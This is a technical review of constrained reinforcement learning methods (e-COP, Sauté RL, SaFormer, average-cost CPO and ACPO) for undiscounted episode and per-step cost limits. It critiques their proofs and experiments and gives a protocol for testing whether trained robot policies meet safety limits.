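### e-COP, a policy update for fixed-length episodes

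Agnihotri and colleagues built e-COP for undiscounted limits on fixed-length episodes. It gives each step h its own value function, so that V_h is the undiscounted sum from step h to the end, and it rests on an identity for the difference between two policies:

cost of new policy − cost of old policy = sum over steps h of the expected A_h, in the states and actions of the new policy

where A_h is the old policy's cost advantage at step h. The proof is short. On average, the advantage at step h equals the cost at that step plus the old policy's value at the next state minus its value at the current state. When these terms are added up along an episode of the new policy, each value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only two survive. The value after the last step is zero because the episode ends there. The value at the first state, averaged over starting states, is the old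 policy's cost. What remains is the new policy's total cost minus the old policy's.

e-COP weights every step equally, whereas the corresponding identity for discounted cost, which CPO uses, gives early steps more weight. In e-COP, an average cost advantage of 0.01 per step therefore raises the predicted cost of a 1,000-step episode by 10, which can be compared directly with a limit of 25. The public CPO implementations lack this correction.

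Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a set of episodes and update the critics.
2. Set λ ← max(0, λ + β × (mean episode cost − limit)).
3. Go backwards through the episode from the last step to the first, and at each step move the policy's parameters to reduce a loss.
4. If a measure of the remaining violation exceeds a threshold, multiply β by a constant factor, up to a maximum.

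The loss combines the reward advantages, clipped as in PPO to limit the size of each update, with a penalty on the predicted episode cost. Part of the penalty is quadratic and starts when the predicted cost reaches λ/β below the limit. With a limit of 25, a λ of 10 and a β of 5, it starts at 23. Agnihotri and colleagues added the quadratic part because earlier methods, whose penalties start at the limit, change the policy abruptly there.

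They prove that for large enough β and λ the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. The proof does not cover the practical algorithm, which evaluates the new policy in states visited by the old policy and clips the advantages. The practical algorithm also uses one set of policy parameters for all steps instead of one per step, so the policy can depend on time only if its input includes the clock. Because all steps share these parameters, the backward pass tends to favour late behaviour, whereas discounting favours early behaviour. The loss at step h covers all steps from h to the end, so the last step of a 200-step episode enters 200 parameter updates and the first step enters one.

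The experiments covered eight simulated tasks, with 200 steps per episode, 500 episodes per run and five runs per method. The limits on mean episode cost ranged from 10 to 75. e-COP's mean cost was within the limit on all eight tasks, and on five it earned the most reward of any method that kept to the limit. CPO exceeded the limit on four tasks, including two where its mean costs were 33 and 35 against a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on only one task, by 0.1, but usually earned less reward than e-COP. The confidence intervals are wide on the harder tasks. On a four-legged robot task with a limit of 25, e-COP's mean cost was 24.2, plus or minus 8.4.

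These results are consistent with a benefit from undiscounted training but cannot isolate its effect, because e-COP also differs from the baselines in its penalty and update. The episodes are short enough to make discounting fairly mild. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last step has a weight of 0.135 in a 200-step episode and 0.00004 in a 1,000-step episode. It remains an open question how e-COP would perform over 1,000 steps, where the mismatch between discounted and undiscounted costs is larger.

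### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, needs no cost critic. The remaining budget that it adds to the robot's observation, written z, starts at the limit. With a safety discount factor γ_c below 1, the update described earlier is

z ← (z − cost) / γ_c

and with γ_c = 1 it is simply

z ← z − cost

While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z falls below zero, the reward for every remaining step is a fixed penalty, whose size the paper calls n. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified environment, since it has no separate constraint.

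Unlike the discounted budget, the undiscounted one never grows. With a budget of 25, a robot that has committed 20 violations by step 300 has 5 left, whether it uses them at step 301 or step 999. Sootla and colleagues set the cost discount factor to 1 in all their own Sauté experiments.

Sauté RL's guarantee is stronger than the benchmark's limit on mean cost. If the penalty is infinite and the optimal policy has a finite expected score, that policy stays within budget with probability one, so every episode has a cost of at most 25. A policy with a few high-cost episodes can still meet a limit on the mean, but Sauté RL excludes it and loses any reward those episodes earned.

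A trained agent uses a finite penalty and a neural network, so it has no such guarantee. Sootla and colleagues prove that, with a finite penalty, an optimal policy exists that depends only on the ordinary state and the budget, provided that, among other conditions, the budget and state respond continuously to changes in state and action. Their pendulum tasks meet this condition because the cost rises gradually from zero at the edge of the unsafe range. The usual benchmark tasks don't, because their cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover them, though the method may still work there.

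The penalty reaches the agent through its ordinary critic, which discounts at 0.99, but the penalty is large enough to offset much of the discounting. Suppose the robot has 5 violations left and considers the corridor at step 500. The sixth violation would come at about step 805 and bring the penalty on each of the last 195 steps. With n = 200, the value used in the double-pendulum experiments, the discounted penalty at the entrance is about 800, far more than the reward of 1. A larger n lets the penalty affect earlier decisions, but n cannot be raised indefinitely. On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising n to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more test episodes with unusually high costs, which the paper attributes to numerical problems.

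The experiments tested each policy on 100 episodes and used five random seeds. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC kept every test episode within budget, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. On two Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 20, a few Sauté episodes exceeded the budget, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO exceeded it regularly. The budget of 20 was the mean cost of an agent trained without constraints, so meeting a limit on the mean required almost no change in behavior. The result therefore shows the difference between limiting every episode and limiting the average, but it is little evidence of how well either kind of algorithm works.

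Without the budget in its observation, the agent on the double pendulum became much too cautious and left a large part of the budget unused, since it couldn't tell how much was left. On the single pendulum, removing the budget hardly mattered, because all test episodes started from nearly the same position and the remaining budget was about the same at any given time. Observing the budget also makes it possible to change the limit without retraining. Policies trained with random starting budgets between 5 and 100 handled budgets of 40 and 80.

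If a task has a step limit, the observation should include the remaining steps as well as the remaining budget. With five violations left in a 1,000-step episode, an agent should be cautious at step 300 but needs very little caution at step 995. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses both numbers to filter the actions of a trained driving policy, blocking any action whose cost exceeds the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps. The filter suits costs that vary smoothly, such as closeness to other cars. With a cost of 0 or 1 and a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025 and reaches 1 only when about 25 steps remain, so the filter would block every violation until then and allow all of them afterwards.

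### Learning from recorded sums

Bellman updates cause trouble at γ_c = 1 because the error in each prediction carries over in full to the prediction for the step before. *SaFormer* avoids these updates by training a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on recorded episodes to predict the next action from what came before. The input includes the cost limit and, at every step, the sum of costs from that step to the end of the episode. This sum is known exactly in a recording, so it doesn't have to be predicted. When the robot runs, the sum is set to the limit at the start and reduced by each cost the robot incurs, like the undiscounted budget in Sauté RL.

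At each step the model proposes 128 pairs of a target return and an action. A second transformer, trained directly on the recorded cost sums, estimates how much cost each action would lead to and removes the pairs whose estimate exceeds the remaining budget. The robot executes the action with the highest target return among the pairs that are left. Without this check, 55.6 per cent of the tested combinations of dataset and limit ended in a violation. The estimates describe the behaviour in the recordings, but the robot may behave differently after its next action.

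The main comparison uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three datasets called medium, medium-replay and medium-expert. The cost at each step is the total joint torque, measured as the sum of the absolute values of the motor commands, because the stated aim is to extend motor life. Discounting does not suit this aim, since torque on the last step wears out a motor as much as torque on the first. The experiments still use both kinds of limit, 400 for discounted cost at γ_c = 0.99 and 4,300 for undiscounted cost. The undiscounted limit for the medium dataset is 4,490 instead, because 4,300 lay outside the range that the data covered well.

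The three baselines are BCQ-Lagrangian (BCQ-L), CPQ and Decision Transformer. BCQ-L combines a Q-learning method for recorded data with a multiplier. CPQ is a Q-learning method that penalises unsafe actions and stops the policy from learning from them. Decision Transformer is a sequence model with no cost limit, and its policy is the same in both halves of the table. Each cell gives the final cost, with the reward in brackets.

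| Recordings | γ_c | Limit | *SaFormer* | BCQ-L | CPQ | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.99 | 400 | 398.9 (4,519) | 421.7 (4,735) | 400.8 (4,728) | 441.9 (4,987) |
| Medium-replay | 0.99 | 400 | 397.4 (3,322) | 417.9 (3,604) | 409.6 (3,731) | 436.2 (4,270) |
| Medium-expert | 0.99 | 400 | 395.2 (9,125) | 425.1 (4,642) | 393.9 (9,870) | 429.8 (5,054) |
| Medium | 1 | 4,490 | 4,487 (4,661) | 4,530 (4,729) | 4,548 (5,412) | 4,532 (4,987) |
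| Medium-replay | 1 | 4,300 | 4,290 (3,019) | 4,444 (3,191) | 4,408 (4,318) | 4,449 (4,270) |
| Medium-expert | 1 | 4,300 | 4,297 (11,000) | 4,469 (4,903) | 4,370 (9,221) | 4,479 (5,054) |

*SaFormer* met all six limits. Both Q-learning baselines missed all three undiscounted limits. The paper describes them as extremely unstable at γ_c = 1 and calls this instability "the inherent issue of Q-Learning".

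The final costs support a narrower claim, that CPQ did worse against the undiscounted limits but BCQ-L did not. BCQ-L missed all three discounted limits by 4 to 6 per cent, and its undiscounted misses were smaller, at 1 to 4 per cent. CPQ was within or very near two of the three discounted limits but exceeded every undiscounted one by 1 to 3 per cent. The paper reports about the same relative spread around CPQ's final costs in both settings, so the claim of instability must rest on the training curves.

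The undiscounted limits were also easier to meet, requiring costs 1 to 4 per cent below those of the unconstrained Decision Transformer, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for the discounted limit. BCQ-L's undiscounted costs ended within 10 units of Decision Transformer's on every dataset, as if its constraint had no effect. These two baselines' failure to meet the easier limits strengthens the case against them.

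The lack of discounting may not be the cause. HalfCheetah episodes normally end only at the time limit. If the code treated that as a truncation, as many implementations do, a Bellman update at γ_c = 1 with a torque cost of about 4.5 per step has no finite solution, and the predictions climb throughout training. The paper's list of baseline settings includes neither the time in the observation nor a rule for the time limit. It also gives one set of learning rates, although the undiscounted costs are ten times as large. A cost critic that receives the number of steps left and stops bootstrapping at the time limit might do much better, but the experiment didn't test one. All the data are recordings from one robot, and Q-learning on recorded data is known to make errors about actions missing from the data at any discount factor. e-COP and Sauté RL were both trained with undiscounted costs in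 live simulation, and neither showed this kind of failure.

The task also lacks the main reason for wanting an undiscounted limit. For Decision Transformer, the ratio of discounted to undiscounted cost is between 0.096 and 0.098 on the three datasets, close to the 0.1 expected when cost is spread evenly over the episode. A discounted limit converted from the undiscounted one would therefore have worked well here.

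*SaFormer* tests the same trained model under four undiscounted limits on each of nine datasets. The mean cost exceeded the limit in 10 of the 36 cases, seven of them on a walking robot called Walker2d. The tightest limits were the hardest to meet, probably because few recorded episodes had such low costs. On the medium-replay recordings of HalfCheetah, for instance, the model couldn't get its cost below about 4,050 under a limit of 3,700 until it had trained on 200 new episodes in the simulator. Walker2d can also fall over, which ends the episode and stops torque from adding to the cost, so a short, useless run can meet a low limit on episode cost.

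### Choosing a method

An on-policy Lagrangian method that already updates λ from the measured episode cost usually needs only a higher γ_c, and no conversion. The other methods take more work and are worth using when late or delayed harm dominates, when every episode has to stay within the limit, or when only recorded data is available. None of them suits a robot that runs without a natural end, where a limit on the average cost per step works better.

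| Method | Episode length | Cost profile | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ_c raised to about 0.999 | Up to about 1,000 steps, even if some episodes end early | Level, or harm that comes a few hundred steps after its cause | Noisy critic |
| Cost critic with γ_c = 1 and a clock | Fixed; easiest at a few hundred steps or fewer | Any, including violations late in the episode | Reckless behaviour just before the end |
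| e-COP | Fixed; tested at 200 steps | Any in theory | Untested on 1,000-step episodes |
| Sauté RL with an undiscounted budget | Fixed, or ending early on success | Any, and above all violations concentrated in a few bad episodes | Less reward than a limit on the mean allows |
| *SaFormer* | Fixed; needs recordings of whole episodes | Level; its main comparison had no other kind | Limits stricter than the recorded episodes |

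## Constraining the average cost per step

For a robot that works without a natural end, the designer can limit the long-run cost rate instead of the episode cost. Twenty-five violations in 1,000 steps become 0.025 per step, and a violation counts the same at step 5 as at step 5 million. The average cost of a policy is

ρ_c = limit, as N grows, of (expected cost of the first N steps) / N

and the constraint is ρ_c ≤ 0.025.

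As γ_c approaches 1, the discounted cost multiplied by 1 − γ_c approaches ρ_c, so a discount factor near 1 approximates the average cost per step. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, argue for training on the average itself because discounted algorithms tend to break down when the discount factor gets too close to 1.

### A critic that subtracts the average

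In an endless run, a cost critic with γ_c = 1 runs into the unsolvable update "value = 0.025 + value". Subtracting the cost rate at every step turns this into "value = value", which any constant satisfies. The critic then learns the bias function:

V̄_c(s) = expected sum of (c_t − ρ_c) over all later steps, starting from state s

The bias of state s is the extra cost, above the policy's usual rate, that the robot will incur because it is there now. Suppose a robot whose usual rate is 0.025 is in a hazard zone, needs ten unsafe steps to get out, and then behaves as usual. Its bias is 10 × (1 − 0.025), or 9.75.

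The action-bias function Q̄_c(s, a) is the same sum when the robot first takes action a, and the average-cost advantage is Ā_c = Q̄_c − V̄_c. For the corridor that leads to 20 violations 300 steps later, the average-cost advantage of entering is about 19.5, regardless of the delay. A multiplier of about 0.05 is enough to keep the robot out, compared with 1.12 at a discount factor of 0.99. The average-cost constraint also avoids a problem with episode limits, under which entering the corridor in the last 300 steps adds no cost because the violations would come after the episode ends.

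Zhang and Ross give the critic update for reward, and the same update works for cost:

1. Run the policy for N steps and compute the estimated rate ρ̂ = total cost / N.
2. Train the critic at each step towards c_t − ρ̂ + V̄_c(next state).
3. Compute the advantage as c_t − ρ̂ + V̄_c(next state) − V̄_c(current state).

Each batch of 5,000 steps gives a new estimate, ρ̂, of the rate. For independent violations at a rate of 0.025, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.002, or 9 per cent. If ρ̂ is too low by 0.002, every pass raises all the critic's predictions by that amount. The advantages depend only on differences between predictions, so the drift does little harm unless it continues for a long time. Smoothing ρ̂ over several batches reduces the drift.

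In practice they use GAE without the discount factor, and they write that this weighs recent and future experience equally. That is true only if GAE's second parameter, λ, is 1. They set it to 0.95, so the advantage estimate still gives less weight to later violations that the critic does not foresee.

### The trust-region step

Suppose the algorithm changes the policy. The effect on the cost rate is

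new cost rate − old cost rate = average of the old policy's Ā_c, over the states and actions of the new policy

The proof averages the advantage formula over the states that the new policy visits in the long run. As with the averaged discounted critic, the current and next states have the same distribution, so the two V̄_c terms cancel and leave the new policy's rate minus the old policy's.

Zhang and Ross use this identity to adapt CPO. At each update, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average reward advantage that satisfies two conditions:

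- The current cost rate plus the average cost advantage is at most 0.025.
- The average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ, which they set to 0.01.

The algorithm measures the advantages in states visited by the old policy, since it has no data from the new one. As in CPO, it replaces the advantages with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It then solves for the best step and shortens it until the constraints approximately hold. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* had stated that CPO could not handle average-cost limits, and Zhang and Ross present their variant as a correction to that claim.

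Both parts of the cost constraint are now on the same scale, unlike in the public CPO implementations, which compare an episode total with a per-step advantage. At a cost rate of 0.035, the offset is 0.01, so the average cost advantage has to fall by 0.01. An update within a KL limit of 0.01 can achieve this if the cost advantages have a standard deviation of at least 0.07.

The offset still needs to be divided by the standard deviation used to normalise the advantages. Zhang and Ross normalise their advantages but do not describe this step. If the standard deviation is 0.2 and the code leaves the offset at 0.01, the update lowers the cost rate by only 0.002 instead of 0.01.

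The algorithm has a worst-case guarantee. CPO's discounted bound is useless here, because on the scale of a cost rate its error term grows without limit as γ_c approaches 1. The replacement is

new cost rate ≤ limit + (κ − 1) · (largest expected cost advantage in any state) · √(2δ)

where κ is Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random according to how much time the policy spends in each. This number is the same from every starting state. It is small if the robot moves quickly between all parts of its environment, and large if it stays in one part for a long time. In the second case, a small change to the policy can greatly change where the robot spends its time.

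The bound is finite but can be too loose to help. For example, if κ is 101 and the largest expected advantage is 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 1.4, although a cost rate can never exceed 1. Nobody can compute κ for a realistic robot, so Zhang and Ross treat δ as a setting to tune. They suggest larger steps for environments where the robot moves around quickly.

They tested the constrained algorithm on three simulated walking and running robots, with a limit of 2.0 on average speed. They report that it learned good policies while enforcing the limit, but compared it only with an unconstrained algorithm. Speed also counts toward the limit throughout a run, so converting the limit to a discounted one might have worked just as well.

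### ACPO and its bound

*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) develops Average-Constrained Policy Optimization, which is very similar to a variant that Zhang and Ross had already abbreviated as ACPO. The later paper calls its method the first practical one of its kind and says that earlier average-reward methods cannot incorporate constraints, overlooking the appendix where Zhang and Ross did so.

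ACPO estimates the constraint in the same way. It uses the measured average cost minus the limit as the offset, and it computes cost advantages from a critic that subtracts the average. The main practical difference arises when no step within the trust region can satisfy the constraint. CPO then moves in the direction that lowers cost fastest. ACPO weights that direction by 0.75 and the direction that lowers reward fastest by 0.25, on the reasoning that less reward usually means less cost in these tasks.

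The paper also replaces Kemeny's constant with a quantity σ that it describes as tighter and easier to compute. Each policy has a transition matrix, which lists the probabilities of moving between states. For each policy, σ is the largest value of 1/√(1 − eigenvalue) for this matrix, leaving out the eigenvalue that equals 1. If another eigenvalue is close to 1, the robot's starting state affects its later states for a long time. The bound uses the largest σ of any policy, and it is looser if the current policy already violates the limit.

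The published version of this bound fails on a small example. A robot moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it can either dawdle, which takes it to the other room with probability 0.005, or head for the door, which takes it there with probability 0.5. The current policy always dawdles, so the robot spends half its time in each room. The new policy differs only in room B, where it heads for the door on 1 per cent of steps. The robot now leaves B with probability 0.00995 per step and spends 66.6 per cent of its time in A, 16.6 percentage points more than before.

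The two policies differ by 0.01 in room B and not at all in room A, an average of 0.005. The largest σ is 1/√0.01 = 10, so the ACPO bound allows a shift of at most 10 × 0.005, or 5 percentage points. The Kemeny bound uses κ − 1 = 100 and allows 50 points, so it holds. Agnihotri and colleagues' proof bounds a term equal to κ − 1 by an average of the 1/√(1 − eigenvalue) values, which is much too small here. The error undermines the claimed guarantee on constraint violation but does not affect the experiments, because the practical algorithm never computes σ.

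### What ACPO's experiments measure

Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO with two simulated robots, a simple point robot and a four-legged "ant". In Gather, the robot collects green balls and should avoid red ones. In Circle, it earns reward for moving in a circle and incurs cost if the circle is too wide. Two traffic tasks have larger state spaces. In Grid, the agent controls the traffic lights of a three-by-three road network, with a limit on how long they stay red. In Bottleneck, it steers some of the vehicles where traffic merges, with a limit on how long the others are slowed.

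The main baselines were CPO and PCPO, a close variant of CPO that takes a step for reward and then projects the policy back onto the constraint. Both used a discount factor of 0.999 in training. Tests after every 1,000 training steps measured each policy's average reward and cost over ten trajectories of 1,000 steps without exploration noise. Each method had five runs per task.

The paper marks the limits only as dashed lines on plots, and reports reward as percentage gains.

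| Task | ACPO's reward gain over CPO | Gain over PCPO | ACPO's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 52.5% | 36.1% | Close to the limit |
| Ant-Gather | 41.1% | 61.5% | Close to the limit |
| Bottleneck | 7.9% | 7.3% | Some violation, less than the baselines |
| Grid | About equal | About equal | High early on, but less violation than the baselines |

The scale of the cost plots is uncertain. The cost axis for the ant in Circle runs to 21. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, the average cost per step cannot exceed 1, so the plot probably shows totals over many steps.

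Factors other than the criterion could explain these gains. The paper says that CPO and PCPO perform similarly in the long run, but its percentages imply that PCPO earned about 12 per cent more than CPO in Point-Gather and about 13 per cent less in Ant-Gather. If two similar methods can differ this much, the gain in Bottleneck may be noise. The gains in the Gather tasks are too large to dismiss as noise.

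The baselines' discount factor is a bigger concern. The paper says its hyperparameters were chosen to show the other algorithms at their best, but it fixed the discount factor at 0.999. When Zhang and Ross tried several factors for TRPO, the unconstrained method that CPO builds on, 0.99 worked best on two robots and 0.95 on the third. CPO may therefore have performed much worse at 0.999 than it would have with a tuned factor. The factor also had little effect on how far ahead the advantage estimates reached. CPO and ACPO both set GAE's second parameter to 0.95, so a violation 100 steps after an action had a weight of 0.5 per cent in CPO and 0.6 per cent in ACPO if the critic did not predict it. The methods differed mainly in what their critics learned, how they scaled the constraint and how they recovered from violations.

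The recovery step probably mattered least, since ACPO did about as well with CPO's rule as with its own mixture. The amount of training is hard to judge. The paper reports 100,000 training steps and batches of 2,500, which would allow only 40 policy updates if both figures count environment steps, but its plots show tens of thousands of iterations.

The paper also adapted PPO and ATRPO, Zhang and Ross's average-reward version of TRPO, by subtracting cost from reward with a fixed weight between 0.45 and 0.60. Agnihotri reports in the dissertation that these versions earned the least reward on four tasks and still exceeded the cost limits. A fixed weight is a poor substitute for a Lagrangian method, and the experiments did not include the obvious alternative, ATRPO with an adaptive multiplier on the measured cost rate.

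ATRPO's tests isolate the effect of the criterion better, although they have no cost limit. Zhang and Ross compared it with TRPO at several discount factors, with otherwise matching settings and ten seeds. On the simplest robot, TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as ATRPO. On a simulated humanoid, ATRPO earned 50.1 per cent more than the best TRPO in runs of up to 1,000 steps and 913 per cent more in runs of up to 10,000. In ten of the long runs, the TRPO humanoid fell after a median of about 450 steps and never lasted beyond 4,806, while the ATRPO humanoid completed all ten. ACPO's tests lasted only 1,000 steps, so they could not show whether it has a similar advantage in longer runs.

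### Where the cost rate and the episode cost part

Suppose a robot commits 50 violations while it starts up and none afterwards. Its episode cost is 50, twice the benchmark's limit. Its average cost per step is 0.05 over 1,000 steps and 0.005 over 10,000, and it approaches zero as the run gets longer. A limit on the long-run average cost therefore permits the start-up violations, however strict the limit is.

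The bias function still contains the missing cost. Adding up its definition along a run gives

expected cost of the first T steps = T · ρ_c + V̄_c(first state) − expected V̄_c(state at step T)

In the start-up example, this is 0 + 50 − 0. A designer who cares about both phases can add a second limit on the difference between the critic's value at the start and its average value later in the run. The limit must apply to the difference because the critic's values are correct only up to a constant.

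Whether the start-up violations show up in training depends on how the code collects data. One unbroken run of 5,000 steps has a cost rate of 50/5,000, or 0.01, which meets the limit. Five episodes of 1,000 steps include five start-ups, so the rate is 250/5,000, or 0.05, which exceeds it. If the code joins fixed-length episodes end to end and treats each reset as an ordinary transition, the long-run average is the average episode cost divided by 1,000. The limit of 0.025 per step then matches the benchmark's limit of 25 per episode. At each reset, the critic must add its prediction for the first state of the next episode to its training target, and it needs the time step as an input to predict when resets will happen.

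Falls cause a related difficulty because the theory assumes that the run never ends. Zhang and Ross restart a fallen robot from a random starting state and subtract 100 from its reward. Other penalties changed the results little, except that the humanoid performed worse with penalties of 200 and 500. A designer who wants falls to count as unsafe also has to add them to the cost.

"Average cost" is also ambiguous when episodes differ in length. Suppose half the episodes end in a fall at step 100 after 25 violations, and the other half last 1,000 steps without any. The mean episode cost is 12.5, well within a limit of 25 per episode. The rate over all steps is 25/1,100, or 0.023, just within a limit of 0.025 per step. But averaging the rates of individual episodes gives 0.125, five times the per-step limit. In their constrained tests, Zhang and Ross compute the cost rate separately for each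 trajectory, which is stricter on short runs with many violations than the long-run average they define.

Finally, a policy may not have a single long-run average. Zhang and Ross mostly assume that the robot eventually visits every state under every policy. They extend the theory to problems in which the robot may leave some states for good but always ends up in the same recurring group of states, wherever it starts. A building with one-way doors violates both assumptions. Suppose half the starting positions lead to a room without hazards and the other half to a room where the robot is unsafe on 5 per cent of its steps. The average over starting positions is 0.025, so the policy meets a limit of 0.025, but half the robots are unsafe twice as often as the limit allows for as long as they run.

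The critic also fails, because with a single estimated rate of 0.025, its target falls indefinitely by 0.025 per step in the safe room and rises indefinitely by 0.025 per step in the other. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) defines its long-run averages from a distribution of starting states and then drops that distribution from the notation, which is valid only if the starting state doesn't affect the averages. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) studies a broader class of problems, in which the robot could always get back to the other room but a particular policy may never do so. Problems with one-way doors fall outside even that class, and for them the designer needs a separate limit for each room.

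## Testing a trained policy under both measures

Training logs are a poor guide to whether a finished policy meets its limit, because they mix costs from many versions of the policy. Some programs, including those in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, never run a whole episode between updates. A separate test on complete episodes avoids both problems. A tester who records the cost at every step can calculate every measure of cost from the same episodes.

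### A test protocol

1. Freeze the policy. Stop all updates, and save any running averages that the code uses to scale the robot's observations.
2. Run at least 100 complete episodes, each with a new layout, and choose actions the way the deployed robot will.
3. Record the cost at every step, and the length of each episode.
4. For each episode, add up the costs without discounting, then add them up again from step 0 with the γ_c used in training. Divide total cost by total steps to get the cost rate, and average the cost at each step across episodes to get the cost profile.
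5. Repeat the test for every training run, and report the spread between episodes separately from the spread between runs.
6. Compare the mean episode cost with 25, the mean discounted cost with the converted limit of 2.5, and the cost rate with 0.025.

Standard tools can do part of this testing. Stable-Baselines3 is a widely used library of learning algorithms. The evaluation function in its *Evaluation Helper* runs 10 episodes with deterministic actions by default and returns the average undiscounted sum of rewards. MORL-Baselines, a library for problems with several objectives, has a function that returns the average discounted and undiscounted sums, over five episodes by default. If cost is one of the objectives, one call returns both averages for cost.

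Five or ten test episodes are too few to judge whether a policy is safe. Suppose a policy has zero cost in 90 per cent of its episodes and a cost of 300 in the rest. Its mean cost is 30, which exceeds a limit of 25, but there is a 35 per cent chance that ten test episodes all have zero cost. A test of 100 episodes will almost certainly include some with a cost of 300, but the standard error of the mean is still 9. Distinguishing a mean of 30 from the limit of 25 takes a thousand episodes or more.

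The way the tester collects episodes can also bias the result. If the tester runs many simulations in parallel and keeps the first 100 episodes to finish, short episodes will be over-represented, including those in which the robot fell. Stable-Baselines3 avoids this bias by assigning each simulation its share of the episodes in advance.

Any rule that ends episodes early for training should be turned off during the test. On OmniSafe's benchmark page *On-Policy Algorithms*, the method PPOEarlyTerminated has a cost of exactly 25.00, with no spread, on a car navigation task. Its episodes apparently stop once they reach the cost limit, so the figure does not show how the car would behave in the remaining steps.

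The recorded steps also contain information that summed costs leave out. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row. They consider the longer run more harmful, and propose measuring the longest run of unsafe steps as a fraction of episode length. They designed this measure for training, but it works equally well on a frozen policy.

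Some environments combine several kinds of cost. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is a set of industrial planning problems. In its scheduling tasks, the cost includes penalties for overfilled storage, for infeasible use of equipment, and for the difference between the action the agent chose and the one the simulator could carry out. Testers who record these penalties separately can see which ones pushed the total cost over the limit.

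When episodes differ in length, the tester also has to say which cost rate is being reported. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses a separate rate for each episode, whereas step 4 of the protocol gives the rate over all steps.

Testing one policy over many episodes shows whether that policy meets the limit, but judging whether the algorithm reliably produces such policies requires runs with different random seeds. Five runs of 100 episodes therefore give a sample of five, not 500, for judging the algorithm. Tetteh and Fleming compute their statistics for each run before averaging, and in their main comparison they call a method safe only if every run passes.

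### Reading the two results together

The table shows four constructed policies in the running example.

| Policy | When the robot is unsafe | Episode cost (limit 25) | Discounted cost (limit 2.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 per cent of all steps | 20 | 2.0 | Meets both limits |
| Late | 20 per cent of steps from step 600 on | 80 | 0.05 | Breaks the episode limit |
| Early | 20 per cent of the first 50 steps | 10 | 7.9 | Breaks the discounted limit |
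| Frequent | 6 per cent of all steps | 60 | 6.0 | Breaks both limits |

The steady policy passes, but a robot that barely moves can pass too, so the tester should also check the policy's reward. On a box-pushing task, Tetteh and Fleming's SAC-Lagrangian policies had a mean cost of 8 and a return of about zero. If a policy earns little reward and its cost is far below the limit, the designer may have converted the limit unnecessarily.

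The late policy suggests that the algorithm adjusts its multiplier according to the discounted cost from the start of the episode. The best fix is to update the multiplier from the measured episode cost. Correcting the converted limit would work less well, because the new limit of 0.015 would be too small to enforce with most critics. If the multiplier already follows the episode cost and is still rising, the harm probably comes long after the actions that cause it, and the designer should raise γ_c. If the violations are concentrated in the last few steps and the policy can observe the time, it may have learned that nothing after the time limit counts. The designer can then switch to a limit on the average cost per step.

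The early policy is safe by the benchmark's standard. If the algorithm constrains the episode cost, a high discounted cost does not indicate a fault. If the algorithm constrains the discounted cost, the multiplier will keep rising and the robot will give up reward for no benefit. Using the measured ratio of 0.79 would raise the converted limit to about 19.8, but that limit would also permit more than 800 violations late in the episode. Updating the multiplier from the episode cost is safer here too. Some early violations may also be unavoidable, for example if the robot starts inside a hazard zone.

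The frequent policy also breaks the discounted limit, so discounting alone cannot explain the failure. The multiplier is the first thing to check. If it is zero, the designer probably forgot to convert the limit, but if it is well above zero, the fault lies elsewhere in training.

### Mean cost and the worst episodes

All of these comparisons use averages, which can hide a few very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (October 2026) measure those episodes with conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is also at most 25.

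Their first experiment trained five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a million steps per run. They then tested each final policy on 100 episodes with the deterministic mean action, using a new layout for each episode and a cost limit of 25. There were 25 training runs, 16 of them on PointGoal1. The last column of the table is calculated from the two cost columns.

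| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% | Share of all cost in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
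| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

FOCOPS, a method related to CPO, needs only first derivatives. Only CPO had a mean cost within the limit, but its robots hardly did the task. None of the combinations was tail-safe.

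If every episode had the same cost, the last column would be 10 per cent. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 it is 89 per cent, so most episodes had low costs and a few had very high ones. TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 had a similar mean cost, but spread over many episodes. A designer would treat these two failures differently, but a multiplier that follows the mean responds to both in almost the same way.

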